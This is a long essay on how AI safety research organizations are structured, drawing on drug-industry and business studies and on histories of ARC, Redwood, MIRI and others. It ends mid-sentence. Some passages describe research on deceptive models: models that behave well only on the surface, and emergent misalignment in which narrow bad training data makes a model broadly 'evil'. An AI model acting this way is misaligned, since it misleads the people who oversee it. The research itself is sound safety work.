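Winer uses a similar approach with academics, giving each a type of network or computation that researchers in their field understand. Newcomers in ARC's stream at MATS, a training program for safety researchers, can design estimators or look for counterexamples to proposed ones, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*.

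Other parts of the agenda are harder to give to outside researchers. Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says the problem of real-world data currently requires too much background, though ARC could probably separate out pieces of it later. Researchers need to understand both ARC's methods and the wider field to work productively on what a model should be aligned to, and few do. So outside help goes mainly to the estimators, while the more neglected parts still depend on a few insiders.

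### Will anyone use a good idea?

The strongest argument that focus motivates people comes from a theory about ordinary businesses. In *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1994) ask why firms turn down work that looks profitable. They argue that a narrow strategy helps a firm motivate employees to look for improvements, because employees have less reason to fear that managers will pass over their ideas.

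As a simplified example, suppose that a serious effort takes 5 units of a researcher's time and trouble and has a 60% chance of producing a good idea. The researcher gets a reward worth 10 of the same units if the organization uses the idea and nothing if it doesn't. When the researcher's team is the only one, managers use every good idea, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The researcher makes the effort because 6 is more than 5.

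If managers can use only one idea and a second team is equally likely to have a good one, the researcher's good idea has no competition 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it has an even chance of being chosen. Managers therefore use it 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Effort is then worth only 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.2, so the researcher does not try.

If one team gives up, effort is again worth 6 to the other, so it keeps working. The organization then pays for two teams but gets the effort of one. Its chance of having at least one good idea is 60%, rather than the 84% it would have been if both had tried.

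Raising the reward to about 12 may not fix this, as Rotemberg and Saloner (1990) explain in an earlier version of the article. The organization pays the reward out of what it gains from the idea, so a larger reward gives managers more reason to use something else.

Suppose the idea is worth 11 to the organization. A researcher who was certain that managers would use any good idea would need a reward of at least 8.3, which leaves the organization 2.7. If another team has already developed a substitute, managers may prefer it even if it is worth only 4, because they don't have to pay a second reward. If this happens 30% of the time, the researcher would need a reward of almost 12 to make the effort worthwhile. That is more than the idea is worth, so the managers can't credibly promise to pay it.

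The same thing can happen when two teams have unrelated ideas but the firm has money for only one. Rotemberg and Saloner cite a company whose managers opposed buying another firm because the newcomers would compete with them for resources. The company renovated an aging plant instead, accepting a much lower return than it usually required.

Once the idea exists, the two sides could also agree on a smaller reward so that the better idea wins. But if the managers have more bargaining power, the researcher can expect very little and has no more reason to make the effort than before.

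### Where research differs from business

The result depends on the assumption that people gain nothing extra from an idea their employer doesn't use, but most researchers can publish such an idea and get credit for it. In the simplified example, the researcher would try again if an unused idea were worth about 4.5 to them in reputation or satisfaction.

The model also treats effort purely as a burden, whereas many researchers enjoy the work. Gillen wants Resolution's agent foundations team to be driven partly by curiosity, because people without it can easily drift away from the deepest questions. The team continues its work even though Gillen doubts it will be useful in time.

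Good ideas also don't always compete. A theorem about learning and a better form of debate could both be useful, and Resolution's founders hope that each will make the other more useful. The model fits better when two teams need the same scarce engineers or computing power. FAR.AI scales up only its most promising projects, so some of its researchers must expect theirs to stay small. This could be more discouraging for people who came to reduce the danger from AI than for an academic, who might be content with a good paper.

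A single agenda doesn't remove competition either. Two ARC researchers could work on rival estimators, and a contest winner could beat them both. Rotemberg and Saloner think a business can credibly commit to a narrow strategy because outsiders rarely know its equipment well enough to supply substitutes. ARC, however, publishes its problems and pays outsiders to solve them. It can assure its staff that they won't lose resources to a team working on debate, but it can't assure them that it will prefer their ideas to an outsider's.

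### From Apollo to Goodfire

Lee Sharkey's move from Apollo Research to Goodfire in 2025 could be read as evidence that a single agenda attracts researchers better. Sharkey co-founded Apollo and was its chief strategy officer. In January 2025, Apollo published work by Sharkey and colleagues on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's weights into parts that do different jobs. By June, the profile page *Lee Sharkey* listed Goodfire as Sharkey's employer. Lucius Bushnaq, who had been on Apollo's interpretability team, now works on the same method at Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*.

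Rotemberg and Saloner's model offers one explanation. Interpretability was only part of Apollo's work. Apollo Research (2026) later said it planned to invest more in research, evaluations and governance, and to have a separate team build products for monitoring AI agents. At Goodfire, nearly everyone cares whether a new method for decomposing neural networks works.

But neither researcher's profile gives a reason for the move, and other reasons are plausible. Goodfire had just raised $50 million (*Announcing our $50M Series A*) and could probably offer more money, computing power and colleagues in the same specialty. Timaeus's staff moved in the opposite direction a year later, from one agenda to several. In both cases the researchers took their agenda with them, which suggests they were more attached to the work than to a type of organization.

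As a mentor at MATS, Sharkey wants projects to draw on ideas related to his own, but he won't assign newcomers a direction because he has found that people do better research when they are motivated to pursue it for its own sake.

### The same clarity inside a federation

A federated organization can reply that researchers join a team, and each team can be as clear about its purpose as a small institute. Large AI companies already recruit this way. In Anthropic's job posting *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the team says it is reverse-engineering models because it believes this kind of understanding is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. That is at least as direct as Goodfire's appeal, even though Anthropic pursues many other kinds of safety research.

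Gillen's team at Resolution offers applicants similar clarity. They can see who is on the team, which research tradition it belongs to and what it is working on. They can also see that its members don't endorse everything else the organization does, so applicants needn't either. Engineers can also choose between building automation for everyone and joining one research program, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*.

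The reply is less convincing for the philosophy team, which is still deciding on its agenda and asks applicants which areas excite them most. That may attract independent thinkers, but applicants can't yet know what agenda they would be joining. A new single-agenda institute could have the same problem.

A federation has a harder time assuring researchers that it will use their ideas. Rotemberg and Saloner suggest that a broad firm could wall its teams off so that one team's ideas can't replace another's. Resolution could hardly do this, since its founders brought the teams together to exchange ideas. It could instead guarantee each team a budget for a few years, which would limit competition for resources without stopping them from sharing ideas. Irving wants to avoid sudden cuts, which gives teams some of that security. A guaranteed budget would give them more, but Irving would have less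 money to move when one team found something much better than the others.

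## Do research agendas gain from sharing an organization?

Researchers attached to one agenda can still learn from people working on another, and Resolution's founders merged two groups partly because they expect this to happen often. Their argument depends on three assumptions: work on one agenda produces something useful to another, researchers need frequent contact to notice and use it, and they are unlikely to have that contact while working for separate organizations. If only the first assumption is true, researchers could get the same benefit by reading each other's papers.

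AI safety is too young and small a field for a good statistical comparison of single-agenda and multi-agenda organizations. The best data come from the drug industry, where companies also run several uncertain lines of research at once.

### What ten drug companies gained from breadth

*Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996) uses internal company data to test whether a drug research program does better when its company runs many others. According to *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003), the data covered up to 30 years and came from ten American and European companies that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. Each program covered one field, such as depression. The study measures a program's output by the number of important patents it filed, and a company's breadth by the number of programs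 on which it spent at least $500,000 a year on average.

Programs in broader companies filed more patents. A program's output rose with the company's total research spending, but not with the program's own budget. This is consistent with researchers learning from colleagues in other programs, although they may also have gained from shared equipment and services.

Programs also benefited from related work at rival companies. In *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1993), an earlier version of the paper, Henderson and Cockburn wrote that this exchange may greatly increase research productivity. They also found that more diversified companies were better at absorbing outside ideas. So breadth may help partly because it lets a company understand what other organizations publish.

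Accounts of the study differ on whether size helps. The 1993 version reports no increasing returns to scale, but according to *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2009), the final version found increasing returns for both individual programs and whole companies. All of these accounts report that breadth helped.

*Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Comanor and Scherer, 2012) describes a 1994 paper by Henderson that apparently used the same data. In that paper, patents per program peaked when a company had six to eight programs, and fell by roughly half as the number rose to 20. For example, if a company with seven programs got 10 patents from each, it would have 70 in all. With 20 programs, it would get 5 from each, or 100 in all, so the 13 extra programs would add only 30 patents, or slightly more than 2 each.

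The paper doesn't explain the decline. One possible reason is that seven programs form 21 pairs that might benefit from sharing information, while 20 programs form 190, which is too many for anyone to keep up with. Managers may also have less time for each program, or may have started the best ones first.

### A weaker result for drug testing

In *Scale and scope in drug development* (2001), Cockburn and Henderson studied the later stage, in which companies test drugs on people. They examined whether each project at the same ten companies led to an application for US Food and Drug Administration approval. Comanor and Scherer report that the companies had between 1 and 42 active projects in an average year, with a mean of nearly 16, counting only those that cost at least $1 million.

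Projects in broader companies were more likely to succeed, while total spending on development made no significant difference. But the effect of breadth was no longer statistically significant once Cockburn and Henderson controlled for lasting differences between companies, in effect comparing each company with itself at other times. A well-run company might support many projects and also choose them well, even if the projects don't help each other. With only ten companies, it is hard to tell whether breadth itself helped or the broader companies were better run.

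Danzon and colleagues studied more than 1,900 compounds that over 900 firms developed between 1988 and 2000, a much larger sample. In the later trials, which test whether a drug works, firms with more overall experience did better, with diminishing returns. But in phase 2, the first of these trials, they found some evidence that firms with focused experience did better than those with broad experience.

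Breadth therefore seems to help more with discovering drugs than with testing them. Alignment research is more like discovery, so this is moderately encouraging for Resolution, but less so for an organization whose main work is running a known test well.

### Drug companies are not alignment institutes

The drug companies' programs mostly had different goals. Comanor and Scherer looked at 83 phase 2 trials at five leading American companies in 2009 and 2010. The company was testing more than one molecule against the same narrowly defined disease in only 12 of them. The drug studies therefore mostly measure whether work on one disease helps work on another. Resolution's teams are trying different approaches to one problem, which probably gives them more to talk about but also makes it more likely that two teams will duplicate each other's work.

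Alignment organizations can also be much smaller than drug companies. Some have about ten researchers, so they may be closer in size to one drug program than to one drug company. The peak in patents per program at six to eight programs doesn't show that Resolution should have six to eight agendas.

Drug companies also have commercial reasons to keep early results from their rivals. Alignment nonprofits usually want others to use their work, and Resolution's founders plan to publish quickly. If drug researchers could learn from competitors despite those incentives, alignment researchers should find it easier to learn from friendly institutes.

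Still, the main finding about discovery probably carries over broadly, because people working on one hard problem often develop tools or ideas that help with another. The case that useful exchanges exist is fairly strong, but the drug studies are much weaker evidence on whether researchers need to see each other every week, because none of them measured how often people talked.

### Lunch at the Rockefeller Institute

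The historian Hollingsworth looked at contact more directly in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002), which draws on case studies of major biomedical discoveries at about 200 research organizations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. A discovery counted as major if it won one of several large prizes or came close. Before 1940, for example, a total of ten Nobel Prize nominations in any three years was enough.

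Hollingsworth and colleagues studied the laboratories where these discoveries took place, along with a control group of respected organizations whose scientists had rarely made any. The successful organizations tended to cover a moderate range of fields, with frequent, intense contact between scientists in different fields. These scientists wrote papers together, met in journal clubs and shared meals. When everyone had a similar background, people were less likely to think about a problem in a new way. But too much variety, which Hollingsworth calls "hyperdiversity", kept people from communicating well enough to benefit from it.

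The leading example is Rockefeller University in New York, which began as a research institute in 1901. It was fairly small, yet its scientists made more major biomedical discoveries in the twentieth century than those of any other organization. Its first director, Simon Flexner, didn't divide it into the usual academic departments. He hired people who had already worked in several fields or countries, so a single scientist could make some of the connections between fields alone.

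Very large organizations did worse on the whole because they tended to split into separate departments and become bureaucratic. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Hollingsworth later recommended investing in small, nimble institutes modeled on places like Rockefeller and Santa Fe itself. But size can't be decisive, because Hollingsworth's six "national champions" include the University of Cambridge and Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, neither of which is small. They also include the Institut Pasteur, whose founders built it around one scientist and his research, so starting with a single program didn't prevent later success.

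Hollingsworth's study is reasonable evidence that frequent contact helps, but it isn't a statistical test. The researchers already knew which organizations had succeeded when they described their cultures, and it is easy to remember a famous institute as friendly. Success may also lead to more contact, since a famous institute attracts people others want to talk to. And Hollingsworth doesn't say how much contact is enough, so we can't tell from the study whether meeting every week is much better than meeting every two months.

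### What this would mean for a federation

In some ways, these institutes are better models for alignment groups than drug companies are. Rockefeller's scientists were looking for new knowledge and didn't have to teach, so they could drop a field or enter a new one quickly. But they could build on experiments that other laboratories had repeated, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as progress.

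The right amount of diversity also depends on who is in the group. Ten theorists with similar training may gain little from talking across agendas. A group of 80 that includes philosophers, complexity theorists and machine learning engineers could be too diverse to do so easily, especially if each team develops its own vocabulary.

Hollingsworth found that central control over research programs hampered discovery, and Resolution avoids this by letting directors set their own direction. But discovery also suffered when organizations left recruitment entirely to separate departments, which tended to hire narrow specialists. Resolution's directors are to have substantial autonomy over hiring in their areas, so they could easily make the same mistake. They could guard against it by asking people from other teams to interview candidates.

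### Tracing an "evil" streak to its source

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from FAR.AI, is an example of a useful exchange between research areas in AI safety. It combines interpretability with training data attribution, which identifies the training examples that cause a behavior.

Influence functions, a standard tool for attribution, estimate how a model's answer to a test question would change if one training example counted slightly more. They work poorly when developers care about a general trait. To find out what made a model malicious, for example, developers have to start from one malicious answer, and the method often returns training examples that merely share its wording.

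Interpretability researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". Kowal and colleagues start from that direction rather than from one of the model's answers. They calculate which change to the model's weights would make the trait more active, then check whether training on a given example pushes the weights the same way. The calculation also corrects for the curvature of the model's error as the weights change.

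They tested this on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave more broadly. In each of their four datasets, half the examples were harmless and the other half were misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty math solutions. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another AI system rate how evil it was. In their main test, on the fairly small model Qwen2.5-7B, the new method beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

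The full calculation was no faster than an ordinary influence function, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161, but shortcuts sped it up. Dropping the correction for curvature and a few other terms reduces the calculation to measuring how strongly each training example activates the "evil" direction. This took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster. In many cases the shortcuts worked about as well as influence functions, but the fastest one also flags examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway, and training on those changes little.

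In *Concept Influence*, a tool from interpretability clearly improved work on training data, but the exchange didn't depend on a shared employer. Six of the nine authors were at FAR.AI, two were at EleutherAI, another research group, and one was at the University of Toronto. The paper's main ideas also came from other people's publications. Chen and colleagues had published a method for finding directions for traits like evil, Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment, and Grosse and colleagues had made influence functions work on large language models. Chen, Betley and Grosse are not among the nine authors.

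Having six people with suitable skills at FAR.AI may still have helped, since an author list doesn't show who suggested ideas informally. The paper combines two techniques, which is easier than combining two agendas that rest on different bets. Resolution's founders hope to do the latter, for example by using a theory of learning to decide whether debate will work.

### Working together without merging

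Drug companies regularly hand unfinished work to one another. Danzon and colleagues found that drugs developed in an alliance were more likely to get through the later trials, particularly if the partner was a large firm. This may overstate the benefit because large firms often sign marketing agreements for drugs that are already doing well, as Arora and colleagues point out. They therefore counted only licenses that firms signed before any human trials. Among more than 3,000 projects, licensed compounds were as likely to succeed as those the licensor kept for itself.

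A promising drug compound doesn't seem to do worse after one company sells it to another, but a compound is easy to hand over because the buyer gets the molecule and its test results. Some alignment work, such as improving ARC's estimators, is similarly easy to hand over. Half-formed ideas are much harder to hand over, so regular conversation probably matters most for them.

People who share an office can talk regularly without sharing an employer. FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a coworking space in Berkeley, in March 2023. By that December it had about 40 members, mostly from four organizations, including FAR.AI, MATS and the research group AI Impacts. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, members had meals, short talks, workshops and a weekly seminar with outside speakers. FAR.AI had about 12 staff at the time, so most members did not work for FAR.AI.

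A shared office gives researchers much of the contact that Hollingsworth found at successful institutes, at far less cost than a merger. Each organization keeps its own agenda, money and leaders. FAR.AI reported how many people used the office, but not whether they produced better research there. A simple check would be to count the papers members wrote with people from other organizations before and after moving in.

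Conferences offer less contact but reach more people. FAR.AI's workshop in New Orleans in December 2023 brought together 140 machine learning researchers just before NeurIPS, a major conference in the field, partly so that they could find collaborators. In a few days, researchers can discover that someone else has a useful tool, but they probably can't work through a difficult proof together. Two people who meet at a workshop can, however, arrange weekly calls afterward.

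A merger doesn't guarantee an exchange of ideas either. Comanor and Scherer cite an analysis by Munos, an economist at the drug company Eli Lilly, who found that large companies didn't get more new drugs approved after substantial mergers and may have got slightly fewer. Managers often close projects that look like duplicates. After Pfizer bought Wyeth in 2009, it closed a laboratory, and by 2011 it was spending almost 20% less on research than the two companies' combined spending in 2008. Smaller companies got modestly more drugs approved after merging, and the groups that formed Resolution are more like these companies.

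The weakest part of the case for a merger is the claim that separate organizations would not have useful exchanges. Resolution's founders partly accept this, since they say they want ideas to pass between research areas both inside and outside the organization. They also expect ideas from ambitious agendas such as agent foundations could improve today's training methods, and someone at another institute could make that connection by reading a published paper.

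A shared employer matters more when researchers can't publish. If an AI company lends Resolution an unreleased model on strict terms, Resolution's teams may be able to discuss their findings with each other but not with friends at FAR.Labs. The same applies to results that could help someone build a dangerous system. The benefit depends on how much of the best work has to stay private, and that amount could increase if companies keep holding back their strongest models.

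ARC and Resolution offer a convenient test of whether agendas gain from sharing an organization when their work can be public. Resolution no longer lists heuristic arguments among its areas, so the people posing conjectures like ARC's and the complexity theorists best able to settle them may now work for different organizations. If Resolution's theorists settle one of ARC's conjectures anyway, the kind of exchange that was supposed to justify a merger will have happened without one.

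## What happens when an organization's only bet fails?

If an outside theorist proved ARC's main conjecture false, ARC's researchers couldn't move to an internal team with a different agenda, because ARC has no such team. The leaders of a single-agenda organization in this position can close it, switch to another agenda, or restate the bet in a form that still looks promising.

No organization in this comparison has closed because its bet failed. Timaeus merged with Resolution and gave up its independence, but nobody had declared its theory a failure at the time. Closures may be more common than they seem, since people who shut down a small institute have little reason to publish what went wrong. Pivots are easier to study because the leaders of two older nonprofits have described theirs frankly.

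### Redwood Research gives up two agendas

Redwood Research started in 2021 with a project on adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that make an AI system fail and then train it on the failures. To study reliability, the staff chose an artificial goal: the system should never continue a snippet of fan fiction by describing an injury. In January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt looked back on the project and what followed in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris is one of Redwood's founders, and Greenblatt joined during the period they describe.

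All of Redwood's technical staff, about six people at first, worked on the project for six months, and four continued after that. They had hoped for near-perfect reliability, but the system still failed on some randomly chosen prompts. The first version of their paper overstated the results, and the staff later published an apology. Shlegeris says they felt pressure to look strong because they were competing with Anthropic for hires. An organization with only one project to show is probably more exposed to that pressure than one with five.

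In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided the project had gone well, which Shlegeris now thinks was premature. They kept some people on it and started a second agenda, interpretability. The researchers developed a way to score how well an explanation accounts for what a model does, then applied it to explanations that other people had published, with unimpressive results. Greenblatt tried to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was", and found a mess of overlapping rules of thumb that he couldn't summarize.

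In December 2022 Redwood was running a bootcamp on this kind of interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris became increasingly skeptical that the subject deserved much of Redwood's effort. The staff spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where studying a model's internals would work better than testing it from outside. They found a replacement agenda after Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked what they would do if they had to align AI systems right now. Their answer grew into work on AI control, and two or three people finished the first paper in about four months.

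### Too disruptive or too late?

Outside critics wrote in 2023 that Redwood had made at least two unnecessarily disruptive pivots and had let several people go each time. About ten people had left by then, and the research team had shrunk from a peak of 15 to 10. The critics approved of Redwood's willingness to drop a weak agenda, a willingness they found lacking in many academic labs. But they thought Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers and should have asked more people for advice before it expanded. They weren't surprised that Redwood had failed to make models robust, because other researchers had been failing to do so for almost a decade.

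One of the project's advisers replied that people can tell this kind of story about any ambitious project after it fails. The adviser thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but worked on it too slowly. After the first paper, the team spent several months on simpler versions of the problem before deciding to stop, when it could have decided in one or two. Some of the delay came from not knowing the literature. The critics then clarified that they did not object to the choice of problem. Redwood's chief executive added that most of the organization's expected value lay in futures where it got more research out of each dollar than it had so far.

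Shlegeris now agrees with much of this. He wishes Redwood had started with a one-month project, assuming its first attempt would be bad, and learned from that. He is harsher about Redwood's interpretability work, which he thinks it should not have done.

The critics thought the pivots were too disruptive, while the adviser thought at least one came too late. Both can be right, because a late pivot disrupts more people. Two researchers who give up after a month lose a month's work. Redwood's leaders had doubts about interpretability before the bootcamp, yet they brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on it temporarily. A multi-agenda organization can make the same mistake, but it may have other work for the people it has hired.

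Failure also seems to have changed what Redwood is willing to try. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now does too little research that would be extremely valuable if it worked.

### MIRI's main push and its turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took longer to give up its main bet. In 2017 its staff began looking for new foundations, other than gradient descent, for building AI that people could align. At the end of 2019 they still thought they were making steady progress, although the concrete results disappointed them. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

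Soares said MIRI stopped partly because its researchers were moving too slowly for the time they thought remained before AI reached human level, so they preferred to look for something else. A lack of money didn't force the decision. MIRI raised about $6.4 million in 2020 and spent a little over $7.4 million, partly on moving staff during the pandemic. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because its leaders first wanted a firmer plan to show donors.

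The pandemic may have helped MIRI's researchers see this. Many of them had moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked in groups. They felt that they got feedback sooner, ran more experiments on the most important questions, and changed course more often. MIRI counted its decision to leave the 2017 project as the biggest of these changes.

After the organization's one large bet failed, some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others started new experiments. The leaders considered either committing to another single approach or becoming a multi-agenda organization, with a more diverse set of projects that could learn from each other.

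Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI kept most of this research private by default, so outsiders couldn't easily find out either. Most of Greenblatt's interpretability work at Redwood is also unpublished. Other researchers may therefore have to repeat some of this failed work to learn from it, which is a loss to the field whether or not the organization survives.

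MIRI pivoted much further in 2024, when its leaders decided that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change but asked whether the existing staff could carry it out. MIRI had probably hired many of them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and public outreach may need quite different skills.

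MIRI has survived both changes because its leaders see its purpose as preventing a disaster and are willing to drop any strategy that doesn't work. Some of its smaller research programs have survived elsewhere. In 2020 its staff named Scott Garrabrant's new framework for thinking about agents among their most interesting public work. Garrabrant is now on Resolution's agent foundations team.

### How ARC's question changed

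ARC's leaders have never declared their bet a failure. Its researchers have restated their question several times since 2021, but their broad aim is still to catch a model that behaves well only on the surface.

| Period | What ARC's researchers tried to do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Get a model to report what it knows | They stopped pursuing most of the approaches in their original report |
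| 2022 | Define heuristic explanations, which account for a model's behavior without having to prove anything | Their definition remained informal |
| Late 2022 | Use such explanations to notice when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason | Mostly on hold by 2026 |
| 2024 | Estimate how often small language models give very rare outputs | Their method beat random sampling but not a search for inputs that trigger the output |
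| 2025 onward | Match sampling on every type of network | They succeeded on some networks with random weights and made partial progress on trained ones |

In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* split the organization's plan into three hard tasks: formally defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether a particular output happened because of a particular explanation. It predicted significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. Finding explanations looked like the main technical risk, since there was no simple reason to think it would be feasible.

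The author was right about the risk, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still lacks the fully understood example that Winer hopes for. But the other two tasks have also gone slowly. In a later overview, ARC called its measure of an explanation's quality an informal framework with many missing details. Work on the checking is now mostly on hold.

Matolcsi's experience suggests that the plan was vague for much of this period. *David Matolcsi's Shortform* recalls conversations with outsiders from about a year at ARC. Within minutes, they usually asked questions such as what it meant for an argument to explain a behavior, or what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument was, and Matolcsi couldn't answer them.

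### Learning or moving the goal?

Researchers who restate a bet may have learned something, or they may be protecting themselves from bad news. Shlegeris says that when Redwood's researchers find they can't reach a goal but can reach a different one, they try to keep track of the change, which helps to distinguish the two cases. Greenblatt thinks interpretability researchers have often failed to do this. Some once hoped to decode entire models into understandable code, and he can't tell whether they have given up that goal.

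ARC does fairly well by this standard. It lists its published research in order and acknowledges the approaches it has dropped. The newest version of its bet is the easiest to test. An ARC researcher wrote on ARC's blog that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since the researcher first interned there in 2022. That is an insider's impression, but the results on random networks support it.

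The choice of sampling as the standard deserves more suspicion. On small language models, ARC's method had beaten random sampling but lost to red-teaming. The researchers then built their main conjecture around the comparison with sampling, where their method had done better. They also moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the earlier experiments.

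However, ARC's researchers had a reason for this beyond convenience. Red-teaming fails in some theoretical cases where a dangerous input exists but nobody can find it. And because the new conjecture covers every network, one counterexample could refute it, whereas it is hard to imagine what would have refuted the plan Matolcsi was trying to explain.

So the latest restatement looks mostly like learning rather than moving the goal. The remaining worry is that each version has moved the everyday work further from a usable safety tool. In 2021 ARC's researchers wanted a model to report what it had learned, and they would probably have considered an estimator for random networks a preliminary step. If they restate the bet again because trained networks prove too hard, that would be much stronger evidence that they are moving the goal.

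### What 235 cancer drugs show about stopping

Three AI safety organizations are too few to show whether groups with a single bet generally keep pursuing it too long. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein studied the same problem in companies that develop cancer drugs. A small company with one or two drugs may have to close or start over if it abandons one, whereas a large company can move on to another.

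Their model compares what is good for the company with what is good for its manager. As an invented example, suppose a successful trial would be worth $200 million, the trial costs $25 million, and the company could sell the drug without running it for $5 million. The company should run the trial if the chance of success is at least 15%, because 0.15 × 200 = 30, which covers the cost and the lost sale. Suppose the manager would also gain the equivalent of $10 million from keeping the project alive, perhaps because the manager's skills are useful only on that drug. The manager will then run the trial at any chance above 10%, so drugs with a chance between 10% and 15% go to trial when the company should sell them.

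Managers at a large company also like to keep projects going, but its senior managers choose among many drugs and have no special reason to favor any one. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected small companies to push more drugs forward and have more of them fail.

They tested this on 235 drugs that publicly traded companies put into phase 1 trials, the earliest tests on people, between 1990 and 2002. Companies with less than $30 million in annual revenue counted as small, and small companies with at least $30 million in cash counted as rich.

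| Company | Drugs in phase 1 | Moved to phase 2 within two years | Of those, moved to phase 3 within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Small, with little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Small, with plenty of cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The small companies together moved 61% of their drugs into phase 2, but only 14% of those went on to phase 3. Their drugs also worked less well in phase 2, where tumors shrank in about 6% of patients, compared with 12% of the large companies' patients.

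Stopping a drug program late is expensive. A phase 2 trial cost about $23.5 million on average, according to an estimate from large companies. At that price, large companies spent roughly $67 million on phase 2 trials for each drug that reached phase 3, while small companies spent about $173 million.

The small companies with more cash did worst. Managers with cash can go ahead with the next trial even if the drug looks poor, while those short of money have to persuade investors to pay for it, and investors may refuse.

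### Could something else explain the results?

Guedj and Scharfstein found that neither the novelty of the small companies' drugs nor the size of their target markets explained why these companies took more risks, though either might have been a reasonable motive. The small companies' drugs that reached the market also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million for the large companies' drugs. This comparison is weak because only seven of the small companies' drugs got that far.

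Large companies might also be better at running trials, which is how Danzon and colleagues interpreted similar results. Experience probably helps, but it doesn't easily explain why small companies with cash did so much worse than small companies without it.

Worse drugs from the start would also explain the small companies' failures, but then the companies should have stopped more drugs after phase 1, and they stopped fewer. Success in a later trial depends partly on which drugs a company lets through, and Arora and colleagues emphasize that companies choose these on commercial as well as technical grounds. So a low success rate in phase 2 doesn't by itself mean that a company is bad at research.

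Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation holds up fairly well against these objections, although the result for rich small companies depends on only 31 drugs in phase 2. Their data can't show whether the managers were protecting their jobs or sincerely believed in their drugs. In their model, overoptimism is treated like a private benefit, since both make a manager continue developing a drug for too long.

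Overoptimism is probably the greater danger in AI safety. Researchers at ARC could find other well-paid work, and most of them presumably want to reduce the risk from AI more than they want to keep ARC open. But people who joined because they believed in an agenda may be slow to notice that it has failed. They also have no equivalent of a phase 2 trial, which shows whether patients improve.

Redwood and MIRI show that single-bet organizations can abandon their bet without running out of money. Redwood had received more than $20 million, about a third of it for running a shared office, when it left interpretability roughly a year after taking it up. By their own accounts, though, Redwood's leaders should have stopped sooner. The drug study and these histories suggest that single-bet organizations tend to abandon their bets late.

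Small companies may still be worth having. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that scientists who start their own company keep control of their later discoveries, which gives them a strong reason to make some. But the same arrangement can make it hard for them to abandon a bad idea.

### The cost of changing direction

An organization that abandons its bet in time still has to find other work, and researchers tend to be less successful in unfamiliar subjects. *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025) found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new research has.

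In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised an earlier version of the paper for its data and breadth but thought it paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The timing of rewards or changes in what journals want to publish might explain part of the penalty.

The penalty for changing fields seems to begin early in a career. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are less likely to be admitted. Those who enroll are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, though the paper describes this evidence as suggestive. The letter might help because it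 reassures admissions committees, or because applicants who can get one are better prepared.

These findings give ARC's researchers a defensible reason to restate their bet before they consider replacing it. The researchers are theorists who have spent years on one family of problems, and each restatement let them keep using what they had learned. MIRI went to the other extreme by turning to policy.

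But the penalty is measured against scientists who stay in a productive field, which researchers whose bet has failed can't do. A pivot can therefore be right even if the penalty is large. To take invented numbers, suppose specialists in another agenda have a 20% chance of success and newcomers have 10%. Researchers should still switch to it if their old agenda's chance has fallen to 2%, but not if it has only fallen to 12%.

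A multi-agenda organization probably has an advantage when an agenda ends, because the researchers who worked on it can join colleagues who already know another subject instead of learning one together from scratch. Redwood's staff had to find their next subject themselves, which took most of a year.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Researchers could limit their own optimism by agreeing on a stopping rule before they start. A useful rule specifies a result, a date and someone to judge whether the team has achieved the result. Christiano expects that if ARC's agenda is going to fail, ARC may well learn this within 6 to 12 months. That is close to a date, but he hasn't tied it to a particular result. Winer has named a result whose continued absence would be alarming, but hasn't set a date for it.

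How much a missed milestone should worry people depends on how often a good agenda would miss it. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, the team has an 80% chance of reaching the milestone within a year, and if it is wrong, a 20% chance. When the team misses the milestone, the chance that the agenda is right falls to

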